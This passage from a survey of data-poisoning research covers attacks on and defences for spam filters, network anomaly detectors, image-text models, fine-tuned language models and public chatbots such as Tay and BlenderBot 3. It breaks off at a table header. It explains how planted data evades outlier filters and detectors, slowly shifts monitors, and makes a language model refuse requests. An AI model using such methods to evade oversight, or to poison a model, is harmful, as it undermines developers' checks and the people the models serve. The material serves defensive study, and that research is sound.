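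Concentrating the planted points also makes the SVD and loss filters less effective. If enough of them lie in the same unusual direction, that direction accounts for a noticeable part of the variation, and the decomposition is more likely to include it among the normal ones. Fitting one of many near-identical points also fits the rest, so training is more likely to fit the group, and the loss filter then keeps those points because their loss is low. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for the linear classifiers they studied and a fixed filter of a common type, an adversary can use copies of just two points, one in each class, to produce any model that varied planted points can produce.

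The L2 and slab filters resist this trick, since a small cluster barely moves a class average. Against them, the adversary keeps every planted item just inside the threshold, which still leaves a lot of room when the data has many features. Suppose items have 10,000 independent features, each varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An honest item deviates a little in every feature, and together these deviations put it about √10,000 = 100 from the centroid, so the L2 threshold must be about 100 too. An adversary can put all of that distance into one feature, placing items 100 units out where honest items rarely go beyond 3. At ε = 3 percent, those items move the average of that feature by 3 standard deviations, and the L2 filter does not flag them.

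The limit of ε from the daily check is little reassurance here because it applies to shares of items, not averages. Poison can move an average by ε times the planted items' distance from it, and that distance grows with the number of features.

Koh and colleagues describe three attacks that choose the planted points in different ways. The first repeatedly estimates how a small change to a point would affect the trained model's errors, and adjusts the point accordingly. The second starts from a bad model and finds data that would make training produce it. The third looks for points that have high loss under the current model but low loss under a chosen bad model, so that training moves towards the bad model and the loss filter removes little. This third attack produced the highest error rates on both text datasets.

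The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters did not weaken the first of these attacks. The L2 filter was essential because, without a limit on distance, a planted point can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on Enron.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector, such as a generative model of real email, would be enough. They argue that even if the defender has a perfect model of the honest data, an adversary can substantially skew the data's averages for many natural distributions, because an item can be plausible on its own and still pull the average in a harmful direction.

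### Why stronger regularization can hurt

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + average loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use it to stop a model from relying too heavily on a few examples, which makes it sound like a natural defence against poisoning.

Koh and colleagues designed their attacks for a regularization strength of λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. With the L2 filter in place, stronger regularization generally increased error instead of reducing it. At the weakest setting, one of the three attacks caused less than 10 percent error, but the most robust still caused 22 percent.

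Their explanation is that a model with small weights cannot fit the planted and the honest data at the same time. Suppose the planted messages contain a word that hardly occurs elsewhere. A weakly regularized model can fit these messages by giving that word a large weight, which leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. A strongly regularized model has to spread the adjustment over common words, so it makes mistakes on honest mail. The loss filter is an exception to the pattern, because stronger regularization sometimes made it more effective. The model no longer fitted the planted items well, so the filter could find them.

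### A guarantee against every attack

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack next year. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack at all. Here ε is the number of planted items divided by the number of clean ones. For any weights θ, define

U(θ) = average loss of θ on clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any item that passes the filter

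The trained model has the lowest total loss on the combined data, and the total for any θ is at most U(θ), even if the adversary plants the worst permitted item every time. The trained model's total is therefore at most U(θ) for every θ. Loss is never negative, so the same limit applies to its loss on the clean data alone. The defender can search for the θ that makes this limit lowest. Every misclassified item has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a low limit on the loss also limits the error rate.

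With a filter that combined the L2 and slab rules, the method showed that the error rate could not exceed 7 percent for handwritten digits and 10 percent for the photos of dogs and fish, even if the adversary added 30 percent as many items as there were clean ones. The strongest attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found produced an error rate of 4 percent. On the film reviews, however, an attack with 3 percent poison raised error from 12 to 23 percent despite the filter. The digits form two well-separated groups, so a planted item must lie far from its group to do harm. Reviews have tens of thousands of mostly irrelevant words, which give an adversary many directions to use.

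The guarantee assumes that the training set is large enough for performance on it to match performance on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean items that matter to the model. The loss function must also be convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, which excludes neural networks. The defender needs the clean data to calculate the limit, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer the method for comparing filters at the design stage, not for certifying a system in operation.

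The most demanding assumption is that the defender knows the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image tests with centroids calculated from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to. With up to 5 percent poison, the guarantee still held. At 30 percent, the planted points moved the centroids and tilted the line between them, so the slab filter accepted items it should have rejected. Error rose to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the photos.

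A clean reference set prevents this, but poisoning can still succeed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses models that keep learning from a stream of data, with L2 and slab filters that the defender has built on clean starting data. The adversary knows the filter but cannot alter it. Under some conditions, the adversary cannot lead the model to its target however many items it plants, but under others it can get the model as close as it likes, and the number of items it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The outcome depends on the filter's threshold and on where the target lies relative to the class averages.

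### Looking for a common direction

Methods from robust statistics instead look for items that are shifted in the same direction, so concentrating the planted points no longer hides them. In the example with 10,000 features, each planted item is at a typical distance from the centre, but all of them lie in the same direction. The variance is 1 in an ordinary direction and about 292 in the adversary's direction, because 3 percent of the items are 100 units out.

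Spectral filtering uses this to estimate an average. The defender finds the direction with the greatest variance. If that variance is larger than honest data should produce, the defender removes some of the items furthest out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has excess variance.

An adversary who knows this method has to move the planted items closer in. If they sit at distance δ from the honest average, they shift the overall average by about εδ and add about εδ² to the variance. Suppose the filter tolerates an extra variance of σ², where σ is the honest data's standard deviation. Then δ can be at most σ/√ε, and the shift is at most

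ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε

For ε = 3 percent and σ = 1, the limit is about 0.17, compared with a shift of 3 under the L2 filter. The formula no longer includes the number of features. But cutting the adversary's share ε by a factor of 100 lowers the limit by a factor of only 10.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea from averages to trained models. Its algorithm trains a model on all the data, then calculates each item's gradient, which lists how training on that item would change the model's parameters. Planted items that change the model substantially must have large gradients that point in a similar direction. Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each item by its gradient's squared distance from the average in that direction, removes some of the highest-scoring items, and trains again. It stops when the variation is small enough.

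The researchers proved guarantees for Sever against an adversary who can see all the honest data and replace any share ε of it. This adversary is more powerful than a stranger who can only add items. With a probability of at least 90 percent, Sever ends at a point where small changes to the parameters could reduce the true average loss only slowly, at a rate of the order of σ√ε plus a term that depends on how precisely the training program works. σ limits how much the honest items' gradients vary in any direction. For convex losses, the excess loss is also at most of the order of σ√ε multiplied by the size of the permitted parameter range.

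Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever and other filters on Enron spam, using strong attacks from Koh's group. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, Sever's error rate was 7.4 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the other filters. That was still more than double the 3 percent error rate without an attack. Koh and colleagues called the result promising and suggested designing attacks specifically against Sever.

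The proof probably doesn't cover datasets like Enron. The number of items it requires grows roughly with the number of features divided by ε. For 5,116 features and 1 percent poison, that ratio is about 500,000, while the Enron set has 4,137 messages. The exact requirement depends on constants and on σ, but the gap is so large that Sever's success on Enron is better treated as an experimental result.

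Both Sever's guarantee and the 2017 certificate limit the average loss on honest data. Neither says much about backdoors, because that data hardly ever contains the trigger. (Spectral signatures, a related method for finding backdoors, looks for a common direction in a neural network's internal features.)

### How much the attackers knew

For the 2018 results, Koh and colleagues gave the attackers the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, and let them choose both the text and the label of each planted item. One could reasonably object that this is a great deal of help, but the researchers defend it as a worst case that a secure system should withstand.

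The attacks did not depend heavily on exact knowledge of the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training before reaching the best weights, all three attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably because the attackers had predicted the wrong model, so the planted items did not fit the one the defender actually trained. A defender who uses a loss filter therefore gains some protection by keeping the model's details secret, at least until an attacker allows a wider safety margin.

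These tests did not vary how much the attackers knew about the data. For film reviews that would hardly matter, since anyone can copy them from the website. A company's internal mail is much harder to obtain, so an outsider would have to estimate its averages from some other collection. The SpamBayes attackers did roughly that with their Usenet word list, but they did not have to pass an outlier filter.

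An attacker's control over labels also varies between data streams. A spammer with Gmail accounts can send a message and report it as "not spam", choosing both the content and the label. Koh and colleagues tried an attack that reused existing items with the wrong labels, and it did far less damage than attacks that could also choose the content.

The planted emails were lists of word counts, which need not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person who looked at one might well find it strange. The models were also linear, and an attack that works on a neural network may fail when the developer retrains it from a different random starting point. The error rates of 24 and 29 percent are therefore poor forecasts of how such an attack would affect a mail provider or a chatbot.

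But some of the filters' faults remain whatever the adversary knows. Six identical messages get a perfect score from the nearest-neighbour filter even if their sender has never seen the rest of the data. An L2 threshold has to be wide whenever honest items have many features. Better secrecy only makes these faults harder to exploit for maximum damage.

### Recent tests on larger models

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) includes a test of loss filtering on Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, 1 percent of which were planted to teach it to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the planted examples. About 52 would have remained among 5,000, so the filter discarded half the data and left the poison rate at about 1 percent. The researchers suspect that the model had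 already learned to refuse requests in its safety training, so further refusals did not produce an unusually high loss.

Outlier filters have done better on pictures with captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers poisoned a web collection called CC3M and used a filter that scores each item by comparing it with its close neighbours. They removed the 10 percent of items with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. Most of the backdoors then worked less than 1 percent of the time, and the model's ordinary performance hardly changed. The result shows that an outlier filter can work well when most poisoned items are separate from the clean ones. Discarding a tenth of the data also does little harm in a web collection that already contains many bad captions.

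*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a newer filter for images and text that adjusts how much data it removes, so the defender doesn't need to know the poison rate. The filter suppressed various attacks across 19 test configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some competing methods. The paper lists adaptive attacks and false positives on entirely clean data as weaknesses.

Developers can try to avoid both problems by having people check a small set of examples to use as a reference, but the checkers can miss poison. *SAGE* (2026) describes a test in which 48 professional annotators examined data from 16 attacks. When the attackers had altered an item's content but left its label correct, the annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poison. The *SAGE* filter therefore allows for poison among its verified examples, and it also learns from examples that inspectors have identified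 as poison.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which knowing exactly how the method works would not help a defender filter out the poisoned data. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's text picks up some of the other model's traits, even though the text never mentions them. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect the trained model's internal workings and test its behaviour before release.

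## Slow poisoning of network-traffic monitors

Network operators use anomaly detectors to find attacks in their traffic. Normal traffic changes as customers come and go, so engineers regularly retrain these detectors on recent data. Anyone who can send traffic through the network can add to that data. An adversary who spreads an attack over many retrainings can therefore greatly shift what the detector treats as normal, in steps too small to trigger an alarm.

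### A detector that retrains every week

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem using 2004 traffic from Abilene, a US research network. Traffic could enter or leave Abilene at 12 points, which gave 144 possible routes from entry to exit. Its operators recorded the volume on each link every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Most links carry several routes, so a surge on one route can go unnoticed in the total.

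The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA). Like the SVD filter, it finds the few directions in which the data varies most and measures how much of each new reading lies outside them. It raises an alarm when that amount exceeds a threshold. For Abilene's link volumes, four directions captured most of the variation. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, normally makes the amount outside them large. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 percent of simulated floods.

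To poison the detector, the adversary sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route it plans to attack later. This makes the volume on that route vary more. PCA selects its directions by variance alone, so one of them tilts towards the route. When the adversary floods the route, much of the flood lies in a direction that the detector treats as normal.

An adversary who could see only the traffic on its own entry link raised the share of missed floods to 28 percent by adding chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 percent. At 20 percent chaff, the detector was close to random guessing. An adversary with full knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, raised the share to 38 percent with 10 percent chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues consider that much knowledge unrealistic and include it as a worst case. A year earlier, *Evading Anomaly Detection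 through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had reported 24 percent missed floods for 10 percent chaff and found that giving the detector more directions did not help.

An attacker with a 28 percent chance of success can try again. If attempts succeeded independently, five attempts would get at least one flood past the detector 81 percent of the time, although the failed ones would alert the operator. The simulated floods were all the same size, whatever the route's normal volume, so these percentages are more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting results on a particular network.

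### Five percent more each week

All of this chaff arrived within one week. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower attack they named Boiling Frog, in which the adversary increases the chaff a little every week. Each week, the detector discards the traffic it flagged as anomalous in the previous week and retrains on the rest.

When the chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 5 percent a week, the detector missed 50 percent of floods after three weeks. At 15 percent a week, it missed more than 70 percent.

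The weekly filtering did little to prevent this. At growth rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent, the detector removed only about 5 percent of the chaff each week. At 15 percent it removed a larger share at first, but after about a month this had fallen to the same level. By then, the chaff it had missed had changed its model of normal traffic.

The slow attack may need almost as much traffic in total as a faster one. Growth of 5 percent a week adds up to about 16 percent in three weeks, while an attack within a single week needed about 18 percent to make the detector miss half the floods. But no weekly step in the slow attack exceeds 5 percent, so a comparison with the previous week shows only a modest change.

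The multi-week test used artificial traffic modelled on one week of Abilene data. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attack. Artificial traffic with no long-term trend should make slow poisoning easier to notice, so the attack's success there is strong evidence against the detector. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the attack would work on a real network.

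### Medians instead of averages

ANTIDOTE is also the name of the replacement detector. It still looks for a few directions that describe normal traffic, but it chooses them with a measure of spread that a few extreme readings cannot change much. PCA uses the standard deviation, which squares each reading's distance from the average, so a single huge reading can dominate the result. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

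MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

The factor 1.486 makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follows a normal distribution. Suppose seven readings on a link are 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12. Their standard deviation is 1.3 and their MAD is 1.5. If the last reading rises from 12 to 40, the standard deviation increases to 11.5 but the MAD stays at 1.5.

There is no efficient way to find the directions with the greatest MAD exactly, so the program tries many angles and gradually narrows the search. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a form of median instead of the average, and uses medians to set the alarm threshold. The threshold is based on a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large deviations than a normal distribution, because real traffic had more of them than the original formula allowed for.

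Rubinstein and colleagues report that the new detector protected nearly all routes and that poisoning had little effect on its model. Without poisoning, its error rates were almost the same as the original detector's. It also removed more chaff from its training data than the original did. This is especially useful against slow poisoning, because chaff that gets through one week weakens the filter the next week.

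The tested attacks increase variance, which the original detector is vulnerable to, so the results don't show how ANTIDOTE would perform against an adversary who designed chaff to shift medians. Medians also protect a detector only while most readings are unpoisoned, so an adversary who adds traffic in more than half of the five-minute intervals can shift the median.

### How fast a centroid can move

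Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an adversary can push a simpler kind of detector. The detector turns each item, such as a request to a web server, into a list of numbers x. It keeps n items in memory, and their average is the centroid, c. It accepts a new item if the item's distance from the centroid, ‖x − c‖, is no greater than a fixed acceptance radius r. The L2 filter on email used the same distance, but this detector is online, meaning that it updates after every item. Each accepted item replaces an old one, and the centroid moves:

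new c = c + (x − x_old) / n

To simplify the analysis, Kloft and Laskov mostly study a version that removes a copy of the current average instead of a particular old item, so x_old becomes c.

The adversary wants the detector to accept a malicious request that is currently too far from the centroid. The best strategy is to plant items just inside the acceptance radius, in the direction of that request. The detector accepts each of them and moves its centroid by r/n. Kloft and Laskov measure the total movement D in acceptance radii, so D = 1 means that the centroid has moved by the full length of r. If the adversary controls every new item, then after i planted items

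D = i / n

With 1,000 items in memory, 100 planted items move the centroid by a tenth of a radius and 1,000 move it by a whole radius, with no upper limit on how far it can move. There is also no limit if the monitor removes the oldest item or a random one. Removing the stored item most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more features.

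A detector that never discards old items is harder to move far. If it starts with n items and the adversary plants i more, its centroid moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. To move the centroid by three radii, the adversary would have to plant 19 times as many items as the detector started with, compared with three times as many for a detector that discards old items.

Unlimited memory makes little difference over short distances, however, and the adversary may only need to move the centroid a short distance. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of real exploit on recorded web traffic. Each type typically lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii from the edge of the accepted region. To move the centroid by 0.18 radii, the adversary must plant items equal to 18 percent of the starting data if the detector discards old data, and about 20 percent if it keeps everything. In one test with full control and 250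 requests in memory, every exploit got through after the adversary had replaced at most 35 percent of those requests, or about 88.

The method for creating the planted requests made them much longer than normal ones, so a length limit might stop this version of the attack, as it might stop the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes.

### When most new data is honest

An adversary rarely controls everything that reaches a popular website. Kloft and Laskov therefore let each new item come from the adversary with probability ν and from an honest user otherwise. (ν plays the same role here as the poison rate ε.) The expected movement after i new items, honest and planted together, is

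E(Dᵢ) = (1 − cᵢ) × ν / (1 − ν), where cᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ

The unit is still the acceptance radius. The quantity cᵢ is the fraction of the maximum movement that the adversary has yet to achieve, not the position of the centroid. It falls from 1 at the start towards 0.

The centroid's displacement, D, reaches its maximum of ν / (1 − ν) when the push from planted items balances the pull from honest ones. Each planted item pushes the centroid outwards by 1/n of a radius. Honest items still cluster around the original centre, so each one pulls the centroid back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, and solving for D gives the maximum.

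| Adversary's share of new items, ν | Maximum expected movement, in radii | New items needed to get 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.7 × n |
| 5% | 0.053 | 4.8 × n |
| 10% | 0.111 | 5.1 × n |
| 20% | 0.25 | 5.8 × n |
| 50% | 1 | 9.2 × n |

An adversary who controls 5 percent of new items gains almost nothing by continuing the attack after the detector has replaced its memory about five times. An adversary who controls half of them can move the centroid by a full radius, far more than any of the 20 exploits required.

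Kloft and Laskov simulated the 5 percent case with 100,000 items in memory and 500,000 new ones, and plotted the average of ten runs against the formula, which predicts a movement of 0.052 radii by the end. A simulated attack on the recorded web traffic gives a clearer test. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server software, the formula predicted that the adversary would need 15.2 percent of the traffic. The attack succeeded with 16 percent and failed with 14. The predictions for the other exploits ranged from 5.5 to 15.1 percent, which would take a lot of traffic on a busy site but might take only a few visitors' worth on a quiet one.

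Measuring the movement in radii can make it look smaller than it is. In the earlier example with 10,000 features and a radius of about 100, a movement of 0.053 radii would be 5.3 units, and all of it could be in one feature that normally varies by about 1. Radii are the right unit for judging whether the detector will accept a particular exploit, but even when D is small, the average of a single feature can be far from normal.

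The formula also assumes that the detector always accepts honest items. In practice, some honest items fall outside the accepted region once the centroid has moved. They no longer pull it back, so the adversary's effective share grows. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and pauses learning. The maximum expected movement is then at most

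(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5 percent and α = 0.5 percent, the limit the paper uses for its web traffic, this gives 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The cut-off therefore preserves nearly all of the original protection if the operator can measure false positives reliably.

### Poison that accumulates before it acts

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed how an adversary can evade accuracy checks made after each update to a continuously learning model. The attack prepares the model over many updates without noticeably reducing its accuracy, then uses one further batch of data to do the damage.

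The experiment used a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, first trained normally for 20,000 updates. A single poisoned batch then lowered its accuracy from 83.4 to 72.1 percent. In the accumulative version, 1,000 poisoned updates first lowered accuracy to 82.1 percent, a drop that an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. A single update on a clean batch of 100 images then reduced it to 27.7 percent.

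The preparation works because each training step moves the model's parameters in a particular direction. The adversary chooses data that moves them in nearly the same direction as honest training would. This keeps accuracy up but also makes the model more sensitive to the final batch. A test like reject-on-negative-impact would detect little harm from any of the preparatory batches, and the final batch can consist entirely of honest images.

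The adversary needs extensive access for this attack. It has to know the model's current parameters, and in the main experiments it could alter every item in every batch during the preparation. Poisoned items made up 100 percent of the data in those 1,000 updates but only about 4.8 percent of all the data used since the start of training, so a low overall poison rate does not rule out a short period in which the adversary controls all the training data. In terms of the centroid analysis, ν was 1 throughout the attack.

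The damage also depended on what the adversary could change. In tests of online learning where the adversary could alter each image only slightly, one poisoned batch on its own reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 80.9 percent. After preparation, the strongest version of the attack reduced accuracy from 80.2 to 69.1 percent. The attack is a more serious concern in federated learning, where people's devices train on their own data and send the developer changes to the model instead of the data. Those changes are long lists of numbers, which nobody can check by eye.

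A developer can limit the harm by testing every update before releasing it. The test would clearly show the fall to 27.7 percent, so users would never receive that version. But going back one update would restore a model that is still prepared for the same collapse. To remove the poison, the developer would have to work out that the preparation began 1,000 updates earlier and return to a version from before then.

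### Keeping an older reference

The simplest defence against small steps is to compare new data with a fixed reference set as well as with recent data. Suppose an operator investigates any route whose traffic has grown by more than 10 percent. An adversary who adds 5 percent a week never triggers an investigation if the operator compares each week only with the one before. If the operator also compares each week with a fixed week from before the attack, the measured growth passes 10 percent in the second week.

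Honest growth eventually triggers the same alarm, after about 20 weeks at 0.5 percent a week. The operator can avoid this by replacing the reference every 20 weeks, but each new reference then includes any chaff added during the previous period. On a route with no honest growth, an adversary who adds 0.4 percent a week stays below the threshold in every period and raises traffic by about 50 percent in two years. Replacing the reference regularly therefore limits only how fast an adversary can add chaff.

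Sudden changes in traffic cause the most difficulty. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* notes that a newly installed application can produce traffic unlike anything in the original training data, which a detector may then classify as malicious. Someone has to review the new traffic and decide whether to add it to the reference. Software that detects such changes automatically may itself be open to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine this question for malware detection in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

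Even a clean, permanent reference does not guarantee that the model is safe. In Wang and Chaudhuri's 2019 analysis of online learning, described earlier with the outlier filters, an adversary could sometimes succeed despite such a reference. The attack needed few items because each one can close a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the adversary's target. If each planted item closes 10 percent of the remaining gap, 44 items close 99 percent of the original gap. The filter compares each item with the same fixed standard, so it does not detect that the accepted items all push the model in one direction. The operator therefore also has to compare the updated model with an older one.

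### Limiting each source and waiting

The centroid formula gives a good reason to limit the share of training data from any one source. If an adversary supplies at most 5 percent, the centroid's expected movement is at most 0.053 radii. But the limit has to apply to the adversary's total share, and the operator sees only accounts or internet addresses. An adversary with twenty accounts, each supplying 1 percent of the data, controls 20 percent and raises the maximum expected movement to 0.25 radii, enough for all of the exploits in Kloft and Laskov's test.

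The operator would also need a separate limit for every route, because a limit on each customer's share of the whole network would not detect a small increase on one route. If all 144 Abilene routes carried equal traffic, adding 10 percent to one of them would increase the network's total by only 0.07 percent. But on a quiet route, one honest customer may account for most of the traffic, so a strict limit would discard most of the detector's potential training data for that route.

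Limiting each source's weight slows learning most when an honest source grows quickly. If a university starts a project that produces 30 percent of a route's traffic and the limit is 5 percent, the detector gives the university no more weight than it would give an adversary. It may keep flagging the project's traffic until someone raises the limit. An operator can exempt customers it knows, but an adversary who breaks into an exempt customer's machine also benefits from the exemption.

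A delay between collecting data and training on it gives the operator time to check the data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for, say, 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. The operator could use the same time to look for groups of related accounts or to investigate complaints. Without such checks, the delay only postpones the effect of slow poisoning by a day. The Boiling Frog attack worked against the PCA detector on Abilene's traffic even though the detector trained only on the previous week's data.

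The delay also applies to legitimate changes. When a new video service launches, a detector with a 24-hour delay can flag its traffic for a day before learning that it is normal. If the launch pushes the false positive rate above α, the cut-off stops the detector from learning until someone intervenes. The operator can let staff approve urgent changes by hand, but a team that receives many requests may start approving them without looking closely.

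## Chatbots taught by their users: Tay and BlenderBot 3

A poisoned chatbot may repeat to everyone what one group of users taught it. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example, although it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released six years later, is much better documented. Its developers expected trolls and tested filters that judge a message partly by the same user's other messages.

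### What happened to Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps. The chatbot imitated a young American woman. Microsoft promoted it with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Within a day Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including some that praised Hitler or blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks, and Microsoft took the account offline.

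According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised on the company's blog. He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*) had exploited a vulnerability, and he admitted a critical oversight. His post did not identify the vulnerability.

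The most likely candidate is the command "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat any text that followed it. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on the message board 4chan. 4chan users began provoking Tay at 11:00, more or less at random, and in his view the first few hours had no lasting effect. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. In a report reproduced by Zeus News, The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were produced this way.

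To the extent that users attacked Tay by telling it to repeat their sentences, the attack was not data poisoning, because a program can repeat a sentence without changing. No filter on training data would have stopped this, but Microsoft could have prevented it by removing the repeat command or checking tweets before Tay posted them.

### How much Tay learned

Thomas searched for cases in which Tay had reused the planted text and found none, so he withdrew his claim, made earlier that day, that Tay had also learned from the abuse. Many accounts assume that it did. For example, PromptRiskDB, which carries the entry on Tay from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states that the repeat command skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay later used the same language unprompted with innocent users.

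Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". This reply is weak evidence of poisoning. Thomas thinks it looks like an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large collection of text, and that collection could date from before the launch.

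At the other extreme, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". That goes further than the public evidence allows. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and his belief that the repeat command was left over from development is a guess. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing what Tay trained on and when. The survey by Cinà and colleagues counts Tay among the real cases of poisoning. It may be right, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without those records.

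Thomas also quotes a clearer case, though it is small and anonymous. A developer's own chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He could trace them to one particularly vitriolic user because he had logged who sent each message. He left the bot running, and months later it still made such remarks occasionally.

### A chatbot built to learn from the public

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 to study how a chatbot could improve through conversations with ordinary people. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a site where adults in the United States could chat with the model once they accepted the terms, and could vote on each reply. The model did not change during a conversation. Its developers planned to retrain it on large batches of collected data, which gave them time to filter each batch first.

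A second model, the safety classifier, labeled messages as safe or unsafe. If it flagged a user's message or BlenderBot's draft reply, the bot changed the subject. This protected the conversation in progress, but the user's message could still end up in the collected data.

The data needed filtering. In an early sample of conversations, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) judged 31 percent of the human messages poor. They rated 42 percent of those poor messages rude or inappropriate, or about 13 percent of all human messages. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, so a user's other messages are useful for judging one that is ambiguous on its own.

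### Twenty users, half of them trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix to compare filters that use this information with filters that do not. The task is to train a safety classifier on messages that users both write and label as safe or unsafe. The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000. Of these, 10 percent were unsafe, and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without swear words.

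Each training set contained 200 messages, at about ten per user, which makes roughly 20 users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled ordinary messages correctly. The other half were trolls of one type:

- Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.
- Master trolls did the same with difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls often labelled at random.
- Safe trolls marked everything safe, and unsafe trolls marked everything unsafe.
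- Gaslight trolls sent only difficult unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

The researchers then tested the trained classifier on 1,000 messages with correct labels, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. They gave both classes equal weight, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error rate of 50 percent rather than 10 percent.

The error rate was 4 percent with helpers only and 31 percent with ordinary trolls and no filter. The test was severe because half of the data came from trolls and about 40 percent of all labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues also kept the training sets to only 200 messages because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

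### Judging the message and the user

Per-example removal discards messages whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. The developer divides the training set into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every message a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The developer then removes the messages whose predicted label differs from the user's and trains the final classifier on the rest. Against ordinary trolls, this reduced the error rate from 31 to 19 percent.

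Per-user removal uses the same predictions but counts the disagreements for each user. If their share exceeds a threshold θ, the developer discards everything from that user.

Counting disagreements by user helps because a single disagreement may be the model's mistake. Suppose the model disagrees with 20 percent of a helper's labels and 70 percent of a troll's, independently for each message. Discarding every disputed message removes 20 percent of the helpers' data and leaves 30 percent of the trolls'. Discarding users with at least five disagreements in ten messages instead removes 95 percent of trolls and only 3 percent of helpers.

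But per-user removal on its own did worse than per-example removal, with an error rate of 23 percent. An ordinary troll labels one message in five correctly, and the filter removes those messages along with the mislabeled ones. It also keeps every wrong label from a user who stays below the threshold. With so few messages, losing good data matters. Even with a perfect filter that removed only the trolls' data, the error rate was 8 percent, twice the rate with helpers only.

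The combination first discards the worst users, then disputed messages from everyone else. It reduced the error rate to 12 percent and found 83 percent of the bad messages, but 46 percent of the messages it removed were good.

The fourth method gives every message a score that depends partly on its author:

score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other messages by the user)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The setting α determines how much the message itself counts. At α = 1 the score ignores the user, and at α = 0 it ignores the message. (The paper's text has the first case at α = 0, which fits a slightly different formula in the BlenderBot 3 report.)

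Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model assigns a 40 percent probability that it is unsafe, so f is 0.6. With α = 0.5, the message scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.45 if they average 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer keeps the message in the first case and discards it in the second. This soft score gave an error rate of 15 percent against ordinary trolls and, unlike the three removal methods, did no measurable harm when all the users were helpers.

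| Users | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combination | Soft score | Perfect filter |
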